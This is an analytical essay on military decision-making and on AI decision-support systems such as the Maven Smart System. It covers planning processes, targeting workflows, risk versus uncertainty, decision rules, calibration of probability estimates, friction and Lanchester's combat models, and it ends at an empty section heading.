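# Military decision-making under complexity and uncertainty, and what it implies for AI decision support

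## How military decisions are made and where AI enters them

In military decision-making, commanders and their staffs choose what their forces will do against an opponent who is also making choices. The commander has the authority to decide and is responsible for the result. The staff, which ranges from a handful of officers to several hundred, gathers information, drafts plans and turns the commander's decision into orders. AI decision-support systems use machine learning or language models to give analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then decides. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces have relied on such systems more heavily in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, than in any earlier conflict.

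### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern one particular fight, such as whether an artillery officer should fire on a rocket launcher that a drone has just found. Operational decisions, such as when to commit the reserve, concern many units and their supplies across a theatre of war. National leaders make strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the boundaries blur in practice. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concentrates on the operational level, where commanders must combine a great deal of information quickly.

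The levels differ in how many conditions must be met before a commander can act. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse of US European Command, says that striking a single target has a handful of preconditions, while committing a reserve or launching an amphibious landing can have hundreds, many of which depend on one another. Its example is Eisenhower's decision to invade France in June 1944. Tides, wind, cloud and moonlight all had to suit both the paratroopers and the landing craft. Eisenhower also needed control of the Channel, enough fuel and ammunition, and some assurance that German armoured reserves would not arrive first.

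Quinn and colleagues argue that most command decisions are about where to put limited resources, yet the Pentagon's modernization projects have for years concentrated on the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from detecting a target to destroying it. They are promoting their own headquarters' programme, so they have an interest in making this criticism. But it fits the public record of AI in use, which covers targeting far more than committing reserves.

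### The planning process and the decision cycle

US Army battalions (units of several hundred soldiers) and larger formations follow the seven-step Military Decision-Making Process for deliberate planning. Suppose a brigade receives an order to seize a bridge.

1. **Receipt of mission.** The order arrives from the higher headquarters, and the staff works out how much time it has.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff establishes what the order requires, what it knows about the enemy and the ground, and what it still has to find out.
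3. **Course of action development.** The staff drafts several candidate plans, perhaps a direct assault on the bridge and a crossing further upstream. Each candidate is a course of action.
4. **Course of action analysis.** Officers play each plan through on a map as a series of moves: their own action, the enemy's reaction, their counteraction. This is wargaming.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the plans against each other on criteria such as speed and expected losses.
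6. **Course of action approval.** The commander chooses a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production, dissemination and transition.** The staff writes the order and hands the plan over to the units that will carry it out.

The full process takes a long time. In past Army exercises, a team of four or five officers typically needed three to four hours to produce one of its products, the synchronization matrix, which is a chart of which unit does what, where and when. Small staffs find the full process a burden, and units below battalion size use a shorter procedure.

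A second, much looser description of military decision-making comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He described combat as a repeated cycle, the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation and restarts the cycle, so the faster side can leave the other responding to circumstances that have already passed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) uses the loop to locate decision support. Software that processes raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the battlefield serves the observe and orient phases, while software that generates and ranks courses of action serves the decide phase.

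### From target nomination to approval

Targeting follows its own process, which starts when an analyst or an image-recognition model marks something in a drone video or satellite picture as a possible launcher or headquarters. If the object seems worth attacking, somebody nominates it, which means proposing it for attack before any review. Well-established checks follow, and Quinn and colleagues list the main ones. The staff confirms that it still has custody of the target (that it knows where the target is now), estimates whether the harm to civilians and their property stays within the permitted limit, obtains legal approval, and finds an aircraft or battery with suitable munitions. A commander with the required authority, advised by military lawyers, then approves or refuses the strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, which may lead to another nomination.

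Lyngaas describes a March 2026 demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that until recently staff had moved detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems". The Maven Smart System, which he was demonstrating, puts the detections into a single workflow for military leaders to consider. This saves clerical labour and means a few clicks can separate a detection from the approval of a strike.

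### What counts as decision support

Decision-support software gives its output to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks a target with no further human choice. Probasco and colleagues exclude physical control from decision support, so guiding a missile in its final approach or steering a drone swarm does not count. Decision support and physical control may use the same underlying model. An image-recognition model, for example, can mark a tank on an analyst's screen or guide a munition over the last stretch to its target after the radio link to the operator has failed.

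Wood and colleagues argue from cases like these that people should stop debating AI in general and name the type of system they mean, because an objection to one type often does not apply to another. Rules can also be specific to one type. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on human judgment over the use of force, for example, concerns weapon systems. But an officer who approves every recommendation without looking at it is still using decision support under this definition, so one can infer very little from the definition about how much control anyone has.

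Probasco and colleagues surveyed systems that companies and governments, mostly American, had proposed, advertised or used. They sorted the systems' tasks into awareness, planning and execution, and prediction.

| Use | Tasks | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Mapping friendly and enemy forces; spotting odd ship movements; summarizing news coverage | MetaConstellation (Palantir) combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social media posts, and detects and tracks objects in them |
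| Planning and execution | Planning resupply; matching weapons to targets; drafting courses of action | DEFCON AI's platform lets logisticians model disruptions to supply and compare ways round them |
| Prediction | Wargaming; forecasting political instability; estimating a plan's chance of success | GLIMPS (Leidos) forecasts instability up to five years ahead from open sources |

Most of the table's information about these products comes from the firms that sell them. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked exact information about how the systems they surveyed work, and Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without testing it. Some products also fit more than one row of the table. Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and Rebellion Defense all promote awareness tools that also support planning or predict outcomes. A buyer may therefore get a forecast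 of enemy behaviour on the same screen as a map of enemy positions, although the map is far easier to check.

### Two earlier attempts

Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe the early versions as intricate decision trees to which programmers gradually added expert knowledge. CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, followed this approach. The Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began developing it in 1996 with money from the US Army and later from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Staff officers entered the units on both sides, an outline course of action and a digital map. CADET broke the outline into smaller tasks, assigned units, routes and times to them, estimated losses and fuel use, and applied rules to add the enemy's likely reactions. In one test, nine serving officers graded charts called synchronization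 matrices for five scenarios without knowing which had been made by hand. The CADET versions took under two minutes of computing and about twenty minutes of editing by a retired officer, or 0.4 person-hours, compared with roughly 16 for the manual versions. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable. The test was small, however, with a single operator, and grading the charts did not show whether the plans would work against an enemy.

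CADET influenced RAID, a DARPA programme that started in 2004 and produced technology that the Army and Marine Corps adopted. DARPA's more ambitious Deep Green project followed later that decade. A commander would sketch a plan on a screen. A component named Blitzkrieg would then generate the futures the plan might lead to, and another, Crystal Ball, would rate them for likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, updating its picture from field reports during the battle. The project has since ended. Neither RAID nor Deep Green replaced the routine work of a headquarters. In April 2025, Quinn and colleagues described the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations, as still heavily reliant on paper reports, PowerPoint, email and the telephone.

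### The Maven Smart System

The system now replacing some of that paper, Project Maven, began in 2017 as a narrower Pentagon effort to label objects in drone imagery. Google took part until 2018, when it withdrew after an employee revolt, and Palantir became the main supplier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). The government now owns the platform, and Palantir develops and operates it.

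Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and other sensor data, intelligence reports and maps. It also uses troop records, logistics data and the status of supply chains, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by the trade outlet DefenseScoop. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects, and data fusion links information from different sources about the same place or unit. Maven then maps friendly forces and possible targets, such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. According to Probasco and colleagues, the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used also helps soldiers choose targets, sends a strike request up the chain of command for approval and stores damage assessments afterwards. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the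 targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax.

Defense Department officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day and that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the campaign (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is about one target every three minutes. The target count doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target or how many nominations were wrong, and a US strike in the same campaign also hit a school in Minab.

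Language models are a recent addition to the image recognition. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, says that analysts go through satellite pictures and drone footage in Maven, and the data then passes to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. These models helped to identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Lyngaas's sources likewise describe Claude as sifting data and flagging potential targets for commanders. So the language model has had a part in nominating targets as well as writing summaries, and its work on the one-page reports affects what information the approving officer sees.

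It is less clear which model does this work now. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the planned migration, and on 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Il Foglio had written a week earlier that OpenAI had already replaced Anthropic in Maven, but that claim needs confirmation. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude the week before its statement, and they mentioned only wider adoption of OpenAI's tools in some military departments. Whatever the replacement is, an operator who has learned where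 Maven tends to err with one model may now face different errors in the same interface.

Use of Maven continues to spread. Ten of the eleven US combatant commands had it by April 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. About 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month over the summer, and since 1 October the Marine Corps' licence has covered commands at every level, including the reserves. NATO has adopted Maven, and Ukraine uses it, among other things, to help intercept Russian attack drones. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence* reports that Poland's defence ministry intends to buy it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence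 Office, which took over responsibility for Maven this year, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

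## Risk, uncertainty and what more data cannot settle

Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options, sorts choices by how much the decision-maker knows about their outcomes. Under certainty, the decision-maker knows the single outcome of each option. Under risk, an option has several possible outcomes, and the decision-maker knows what they are and how probable each one is. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker does not know the probabilities and may not even be able to list the outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He observed that people used "risk" loosely for any sort of uncertainty, and he reserved the word for uncertainty that can be measured.

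Gunnery comes close to certainty because a shell's flight obeys physical laws, as Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*. A computer with good measurements of the wind, propellant temperature and barrel wear can calculate where to aim. His examples of risk include the chance of equipment failure, which a unit can estimate from its maintenance records, and the chance that a particular arrangement of sensors will detect something. Uncertainty arises when enemies hide their intentions, change their tactics or do something unprecedented, and he considers it the dominant condition in military operations.

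Simulations can make uncertainty look like risk by giving precise probabilities for a battle whose real probabilities nobody knows. Ogîgău-Neamțiu lists campaign simulations under risk, because a program such as STORM runs a plan thousands of times with different random draws and reports how often it succeeded and with what losses. But those results depend on the assumptions programmers wrote into the model. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research which found that, apart from models based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

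Tolk and Kunde (2010), reporting in *Decision Support Systems* on studies for the German defence ministry, found that commanders most needed help with one-off decisions under uncertainty, where the tools had least to offer. There were plenty of methods for routine decisions under certainty or risk, such as choosing a route or storing ammunition. Tolk and Kunde also describe a NATO scheme that classes decisions as "simple" when knowing the facts leaves no real choice. Machines could in principle take over these decisions, while complex ones stay with the commander.

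### What data can cure

A brigade that has to seize a bridge may not know how many tanks are behind the next ridge or whether the bridge will carry its vehicles. A drone could count the tanks, and an engineer could work out how much the bridge can carry. The brigade also may not know whether the opposing commander will send his reserve to the bridge tomorrow, and no sensor can find that out if he has not yet decided.

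Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to show why some uncertainty survives any amount of data. After 100 tosses, an observer can usually estimate the chance of heads to within about ten percentage points, and after 10,000 tosses to within one. The extra tosses improve the estimate but don't help predict the next toss, which is still as likely to land tails as heads, so that uncertainty is irreducible. By Knight's definition, the coin is a case of risk because the observer knows the odds almost exactly. The outcome of a battle is also irreducibly uncertain, but usually nobody knows the odds.

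How much uncertainty counts as irreducible depends partly on when the decision must be made. A high-speed camera and some physics could probably predict a coin toss once the coin is in the air, but bets must be placed before then. Similarly, a commander can use only what the staff can find out before the order has to go out. Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, as Probasco and colleagues note, even though meteorologists have abundant measurements and understand the physics well. Someone planning a landing three weeks away has no useful forecast for that day, but will have one if the final decision can wait until a few days before.

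An official Russian text that Probasco and colleagues quote credits AI with "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", while CSET's summary of its own report calls certainty an "impossible goal". At best, the Russian claim could be true of facts such as how many tanks are behind a ridge, and only if the enemy has not hidden any or put out decoys.

### Clausewitz on information in war

In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie hidden in "clouds of great uncertainty". He did not calculate the fraction, so it is best read as an experienced officer's impression. In his chapter on information, he wrote that much of what a commander hears is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. Writers usually call this the "fog of war", but Kiesling (2001)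 points out that Clausewitz never used that phrase, used fog to describe war's ambiguities in only one passage, and did not treat uncertainty as more important than danger or physical exertion.

Clausewitz thought reports could do the most damage when they agreed. An officer who receives contradictory reports has a reason to examine them. If each new report confirms and embellishes the last, he may act in haste on a picture that soon turns out to be false. For example, suppose a staff puts the chance that a building is an enemy headquarters at 20%, and that a report saying so is three times as likely if the building is a headquarters as if it isn't. One report should raise the estimate to about 43%, and three independent reports should raise it to about 87%. But if all three repeat the same rumour, the estimate should stay at 43%. Software that merges sources will quickly and often mistake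 repeated reports for independent ones unless it tracks where each report came from.

More information can also leave a commander less sure. Clausewitz explained that news in war arrives a piece at a time, and that a single piece more often causes hesitation than overturns the plan. A headquarters with live feeds from dozens of drones receives such pieces all day.

Clausewitz still told officers to take the "law of probability" as their guide, along with knowledge of people and good judgment. In his chapter on theory, he added that the difficulties grow with rank, because a junior officer has fewer aims and means to consider and can see more of the relevant facts with his own eyes. He advised a senior commander facing a flood of alarming reports to hold to his first conviction, which would "in the end prove true". That seems weak advice, since a commander whose first conviction was wrong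 would hold to it just as firmly.

### Three plans and the rules for choosing between them

A staff that agrees on all the facts can still disagree about the plan, because there are several reasonable rules for choosing one. Suppose the staff has drafted three courses of action, and the enemy may turn out to be weak, medium or strong. The scores in this table are invented. Higher is better, and −9 stands for something like the loss of much of the force.

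| Plan | Weak enemy | Medium enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 5 | −9 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 2 |

**Expected value** multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. If the staff thinks the chances of a weak, medium and strong enemy are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bold plan comes to 5 + 1.5 − 1.8 = 4.7. The middle plan comes to 4.2 and the cautious plan to 2, so the bold plan ranks first under this rule.

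**Maximin** chooses the plan with the highest worst score and needs no probabilities. The worst scores of the three plans are −9, 0 and 2, so it chooses the cautious plan, which scores 2. Its weakness is that it would choose the same plan even if the chance of a strong enemy were one in a million.

**Minimax regret** also works without probabilities and selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret against a given enemy is the gap between its score and the best plan's score against that enemy. Against a weak enemy the bold plan is best, so the middle plan has a regret of 4 and the cautious plan 8. Against a strong enemy the cautious plan is best, so the bold plan has a regret of 11 and the middle plan 2. The regrets against a medium enemy are smaller and don't affect the result. The largest regret is therefore 11 for the bold plan, 4 for the middle plan and 8 for the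 cautious plan, so the rule selects the middle plan.

Minimax regret can switch from one plan to another when the staff adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose they add a prepared ambush that scores 10 against a strong enemy and −20 against the other two. Nobody would choose it on these odds, but it raises the best available score against a strong enemy to 10. The middle plan's largest regret therefore rises from 4 to 10, while the cautious plan's stays at 8, so minimax regret now selects the cautious plan. Software that generates dozens of candidate plans and ranks them by regret could change its recommendation for the same reason.

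So three defensible rules give three different answers from the same table. A program that displays only its top-ranked plan has applied one such rule, and the commander needs to know which. Someone also has to choose the scores, such as rating a shattered brigade −9 rather than −50.

Expected value is the most familiar of the rules, but a small change in the probabilities can change its answer here. Moving five points of probability from a weak enemy to a strong one makes the chances 0.45 for weak, 0.3 for medium and 0.25 for strong. The bold plan then scores 3.75 and the middle plan 3.9, so the recommendation changes. If the chance of a medium enemy stays at 0.3, the switch comes when the chance of a strong enemy reaches about 24%. An intelligence estimate is very unlikely to be precise enough to tell 20% from 25%.

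We can use the same numbers to calculate the value of reconnaissance. If the staff could learn the enemy's strength beforehand, the commander would always pick the best plan for it, and the expected score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.9. That is 2.2 points better than choosing the bold plan without this information, so a delay for more scouting is worth at most 2.2 points. But scouting cannot achieve this gain if the enemy's strength depends on reinforcements that the opposing commander has not yet decided to send.

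### Deep uncertainty and robust decision-making

Calculating expected value requires one agreed set of probabilities and one agreed set of scores for the outcomes. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that began by advising the Air Force, use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how probable the main inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for these situations called robust decision-making.

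Robust decision-making looks for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions, even if some other plan beats it under any particular set. Conventional analysis instead predicts what will happen and looks for the plan that does best if the prediction is right. In robust decision-making, analysts start with a candidate plan and run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions on each run. They identify the combinations of assumptions under which the plan fails and describe these in terms the decision-maker can recognize. The attack on the bridge might fail, for instance, whenever the enemy has more than two battalions and repairs to the bridge take longer than six hours. The analysts then look for changes that would protect the plan, such as bringing a spare bridging unit, and test the amended plan under the same assumptions. Finally,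 they show the decision-maker how the candidate plans compare and when each one fails.

For the three plans, with the chance of a medium enemy again at 30%, this approach would report the range of probabilities over which each plan has the highest expected value. The bold plan leads when the chance of a strong enemy is below about 24%, the middle plan from there to about 57%, and the cautious plan above that. The commander now only has to judge whether the chance of a strong enemy is clearly below one in four, not whether it is 20% or 25%. If nobody can say with confidence that it is below one in four, the middle plan looks like the safer choice.

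The method still needs a model that connects plans to results, and running a poor model ten thousand times will not reveal something its programmers left out. The method also takes time. Some of its best-known uses are in public planning problems such as water supply, where analysts can work for months. There may be time for that when drafting a campaign plan well before a war, but not when deciding whether to fire on a launcher before it moves.

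### What a "70% chance of success" can mean

Some vendors propose software that estimates a course of action's probability of success. Suppose it shows 70% for an attack on a bridge. The attack will happen once, and it will either succeed or fail.

The 70% figure could be a frequency, meaning that about 70% of similar attacks in the past succeeded. Somebody had to decide which attacks count as similar, and river crossings by any army since 1940 might give a different number from crossings by brigades of this size against this enemy. The figure could instead mean that the attack succeeded in 700 of 1,000 simulated battles, which is a fact about the simulation. It could also express a degree of belief, meaning that whoever set it would accept a bet on the attack at those odds. A language model might also write "70%" because such a number fits the sentence, with no count or simulation behind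 it. These figures deserve very different amounts of trust but look the same on a screen.

People also read such figures differently. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Eichler, an Air Force pilot, and Thompson, a data engineer, imagine a soldier whose drone detects three men approaching and rates them 59% likely to be hostile. His tablet offers to investigate further, hand the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or coordinate a strike. They suggest that one soldier would treat 59% as a coin toss and another as a near certainty, depending on temperament and experience. They compare this with the 2016 American election, when forecasters gave Hillary Clinton roughly a 70% chance and many people decided after she lost that the forecasts had failed. A single loss can't show that, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. By the same reasoning, one successful attack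 on a bridge would not show that 70% was right.

Only a series of forecasts can show whether a system's stated probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the forecasts are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the plans it rates at 70% succeed, and of the groups of men it rates 59% likely to be hostile, about 59% are hostile and 41% are not. An uncalibrated score of 59 gives the soldier much less information, which matters a great deal if a rule permits action above some threshold.

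Checking calibration takes many cases. If a system gives ten plans a 70% chance of success when such plans really succeed only half the time, seven or more would still succeed by chance about 17% of the time, and its users would see nothing wrong. Measuring the true rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 plans with the same rating, assuming independent outcomes. Analysts can check more than that many detections from an image-recognition model in an afternoon, by looking at the objects it marked as vehicles. But a headquarters may commit its reserve only a handful of times in a war, which is too few to check a system's ratings for that decision.

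Plans pose a further problem because only one of them gets tried. If the software gives the bold plan 70% and the middle plan 60%, and the commander chooses the bold plan, nobody will learn how the middle plan would have gone. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that calibration and similar indicators are a good basis for trusting systems that describe the current situation, but help least with plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or work despite resting on a spurious correlation.

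A useful system has to be well calibrated and also give higher probabilities of success to the plans that are more likely to work. If 60% of all operations succeed, a program that gives every plan a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

### Whether every uncertainty has a probability

Many decision theorists reject Knight's distinction. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which people can discover by asking themselves which bets they would take. Suppose a commander would rather bet that the enemy is strong than bet on drawing a marked card from a pack in which one card in ten is marked, but would prefer the card bet if one in four were marked. His probability that the enemy is strong then lies between 10% and 25%, whether or not he has any statistics. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form. He proved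 that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as though they had assigned definite probabilities to events and were maximizing the expected value of the outcome to them.

There is also a practical argument for this position. The commander has to choose something, and waiting is a choice. If the chance of a medium enemy is 30%, anyone who picks the bold plan over the middle one on expected value is acting as though the chance of a strong enemy is less than 24%. It seems better to state that number, so that the staff can dispute it and revise it when new reports arrive, than to say only that the situation is uncertain.

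Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, answered with cases in which reasonable people's choices fit no set of probabilities. According to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015), he tried out his critique on fellow decision theorists at Harvard and RAND in the late 1950s before publishing it in 1961. The version in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve) uses an urn with ten red balls and twenty others, which are black or white in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a prize for drawing red to the same prize for drawing black. But many of the same people prefer a prize for drawing "black or white" to the same prize for drawing "red or white".

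Each choice seems sensible because the person knows the odds of winning, which are exactly one in three for red and exactly two in three for "black or white". But no mixture of balls in the urn could justify both choices on probability alone. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring "black or white" to "red or white" implies that black is more likely than red, because white wins in both of those bets. Ellsberg called situations like this ambiguous.

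A Bayesian can reply that people who choose this way are making a mistake, much as people make mistakes in arithmetic. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that the behaviour is deliberate and that many people follow a definite rule, acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. In the three-plan example, a commander who estimates a 20% chance of a strong enemy but acts as if it were 25% would choose the middle plan, and that choice isn't obviously a mistake. Researchers still dispute how common the pattern is. Binmore and colleagues looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the known and the unknown bets. They found aversion to ambiguity only as a secondary effect, and most of their results fitted better with people treating the unknown colours as equally likely.

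The Bayesians seem right that a commander can always give a probability. Ellsberg's cases show that a single probability leaves out how much evidence supports it. Suppose a 20% chance of a strong enemy comes from five earlier encounters, one of them with a strong force. If the next encounter is also with a strong force, the record becomes two in six and the estimate rises to 33%, which is enough to change the choice of plan. If the 20% comes from 500 encounters, one more strong force raises it only to 20.2%, and the choice stays the same. A careful Bayesian keeps track of this difference when updating, but a commander who sees only "20%" on a screen can't tell how much evidence is behind the estimate.

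Reporting a range would convey some of the uncertainty. If the staff can say only that the chance of a strong enemy is between 15% and 30%, and the chance of a medium enemy stays at 30%, the bold plan's expected score runs from 2.8 to 5.65 and the middle plan's from 3.6 to 4.5. These ranges show the commander that the bold plan could be clearly better or clearly worse than the middle plan, which the single figures of 4.7 and 4.2 do not show.

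## Complexity, friction and the limits of data about war

Complexity is interaction among many parts that makes the behaviour of the whole impossible to predict from the parts taken separately. For example, a brigade's staff may know how long each of two convoys needs to reach a bridge but misjudge how long both will need on the same road, with refugees coming the other way, because the convoys and refugees slow each other down. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) defines complexity in much the same way and calls properties that appear only in the whole "emergent". A traffic jam is emergent because no single truck could cause one on an empty road.

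### Complicated, complex and uncertain

A problem with thousands of parts can be complicated without being complex. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, explains the difference through two properties of linear systems. Proportionality means that doubling the input doubles the output. Additivity means that the whole equals the sum of its parts, so analysts can split a problem up, solve the pieces and add the answers. A division's ammunition order may run to thousands of lines, but it has both properties, because twice as many guns need about twice as many shells and the total is the sum of what each battery needs. Convoys that delay each other lack additivity, so analysts can't plan each one separately and then combine the plans.

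Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who mostly work at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a military unit as part of an open system that includes terrain, weather, civilians and the enemy. They say that the unit's situation becomes more complex as the number of variables grows, but this is true only if the variables affect each other. Ten thousand independent stock counts, for example, are simple enough for a computer to add up in an instant.

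Complexity also differs from uncertainty. A coin toss is uncertain but not complex, and someone can know every rule of a system and still be unable to forecast it. Beyerchen's example is a weather model that Edward Lorenz built in the early 1960s from three linked equations. Lorenz wrote the equations himself, but with certain settings a tiny change in the starting values produced an entirely different sequence of weather. In a chaotic system like this, the rules fix the outcome, but small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless.

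### Friction

Clausewitz called the accumulated small difficulties that make real war differ from war on paper "friction". His example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his day's journey in a few hours. He finds no good horses at the next post, the road runs through hills, night falls, and he is glad to find any lodging. Clausewitz explained that an army is harder to manage than it looks because it consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause delays.

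The traveller's story has no enemy in it. An essay in War on the Rocks describes friction as a relation between a force's own plans and its actions. An opponent can create situations that increase friction but cannot cause it directly.

Small difficulties add up quickly. If an attack on the bridge has 100 steps that fail independently, each with a 99% chance of going to plan, the chance that all 100 go to plan is about 37%. With 20 such steps, it is 82%. Software that treats every step as certain will therefore tend to overrate elaborate plans. A staff can allow for this friction by keeping spare time and vehicles, because it can expect about one failure in 100 steps even though it doesn't know which step will fail.

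Beyerchen emphasizes a kind of friction that is harder to allow for, in which a small failure grows. For example, a fuel truck breaks down, so one company arrives late and leaves a gap in the line where the enemy happens to attack. Nobody could have predicted that this truck would matter more than the others. Beyerchen also compares friction to noise on a communications line, because orders and reports both lose accuracy as they pass through the ranks. Decision-support software receives those reports, and its recommendations become orders that pass through the same ranks.

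### Clausewitz as a theorist of nonlinearity

Beyerchen argues that Clausewitz, in *On War*, saw every war as a nonlinear phenomenon whose course nobody can calculate in advance. Clausewitz compared war to two wrestlers struggling, who get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. He also described feedback after a lost battle, when abandoned weapons and desertions lower the defeated army's morale, and lower morale leads to further losses.

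Beyerchen's main evidence is a passage in which Clausewitz says that a theory of war must keep its balance among three tendencies: popular passion, chance and government policy. The standard English translation compares such a theory to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released over three equally strong magnets darts among them in a long, intricate pattern, and a second release will almost certainly not repeat it. The pendulum obeys Newton's laws, but an observer can predict only the general kind of pattern, not the path. Beyerchen does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory, and he grants that *On War* treats some relationships as proportional.

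The magnet image is weaker evidence than it looks. Clausewitz's German, which Beyerchen quotes, uses the phrase "points of attraction" without mentioning a magnet or a pendulum. The Marine Corps Association's *Maneuverist No. 3* points out that two of Clausewitz's most important concepts, friction and the centre of gravity, come directly from Newtonian mechanics, the science that did most to make linear thinking respectable. Clausewitz also wrote at length about planning, and he can be read as telling commanders to predict the enemy's responses and build them into the plan. That advice would make little sense if he had thought prediction hopeless.

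Beyerchen could reply that a commander may foresee an opponent's likely next move without being able to foresee the campaign, and the passages on wrestling and defeat support him. But his evidence comes from Clausewitz's book, so it can only show what Clausewitz believed about war. Showing that war itself is nonlinear, and how badly this limits forecasts, takes models and data.

### Lanchester's square law

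Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published one of the first mathematical models of combat in 1914. He assumed that every unit on each side can fire at the enemy, so the rate at which a side loses units is proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. Suppose 1,000 tanks fight 900 equally good ones, and each knocks out enemy tanks at a rate of one per hundred minutes. In the first minute the larger side loses about 9 tanks and the smaller side about 10. The larger side's lead has grown, so it does slightly better in the next minute, and this continues until the smaller side has no tanks left after about two and a half hours.

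Under these assumptions, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. The larger side starts with 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the smaller with 900² = 810,000. The difference is 190,000, and its square root is the number of survivors, about 436. So an 11% advantage in numbers lets the larger side destroy its opponent and keep about 44% of its force.

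Suppose that each of the 900 is 20% more effective because of better crews or guns. The smaller side's strength becomes 1.2 × 810,000 = 972,000, and the larger side wins with only 167 left. If the advantage is 25%, the smaller side's strength is 1,012,500 and it wins. Its surplus of 12,500, divided by 1.25, is 10,000, and the square root of that gives 100 survivors. The forecast reverses at an advantage of about 23.5%. As with the choice among the three plans, an intelligence estimate is unlikely to be precise enough to show whether the enemy's advantage is above or below that figure.

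Lanchester also proposed a linear law, usually applied to fire into an area where the shooters can't see individual targets. Under this law, a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, rather than by the square of its numbers. The choice between the linear and square laws matters as much as the estimate of effectiveness.

| Smaller side's advantage per unit | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
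|---|---|---|
| None | Larger side wins with 436 left | Larger side wins with 100 left |
| 20% | Larger side wins with 167 left | Smaller side wins with 67 left |
| 25% | Smaller side wins with 100 left | Smaller side wins with 100 left |

Small errors reverse the forecast only when the sides are nearly equal in strength. If 1,000 tanks fight 500, Lanchester's square law predicts that the larger side will have 866 left if quality is equal and 829 if the smaller side's tanks are 25% better. The smaller side's tanks would have to be four times as effective to match the larger side. A rough estimate of quality is therefore enough to forecast the winner in this case, but commanders are likely to want help most when the sides are closely matched.

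The example doesn't show that war is chaotic, because Lanchester's equations for the rates of loss are linear, and a linear system cannot be chaotic. The square law has a single tipping point, where the winner changes from the larger force to the smaller one, and extra quality or numbers always help the force that has them.

### When more force gives a worse result

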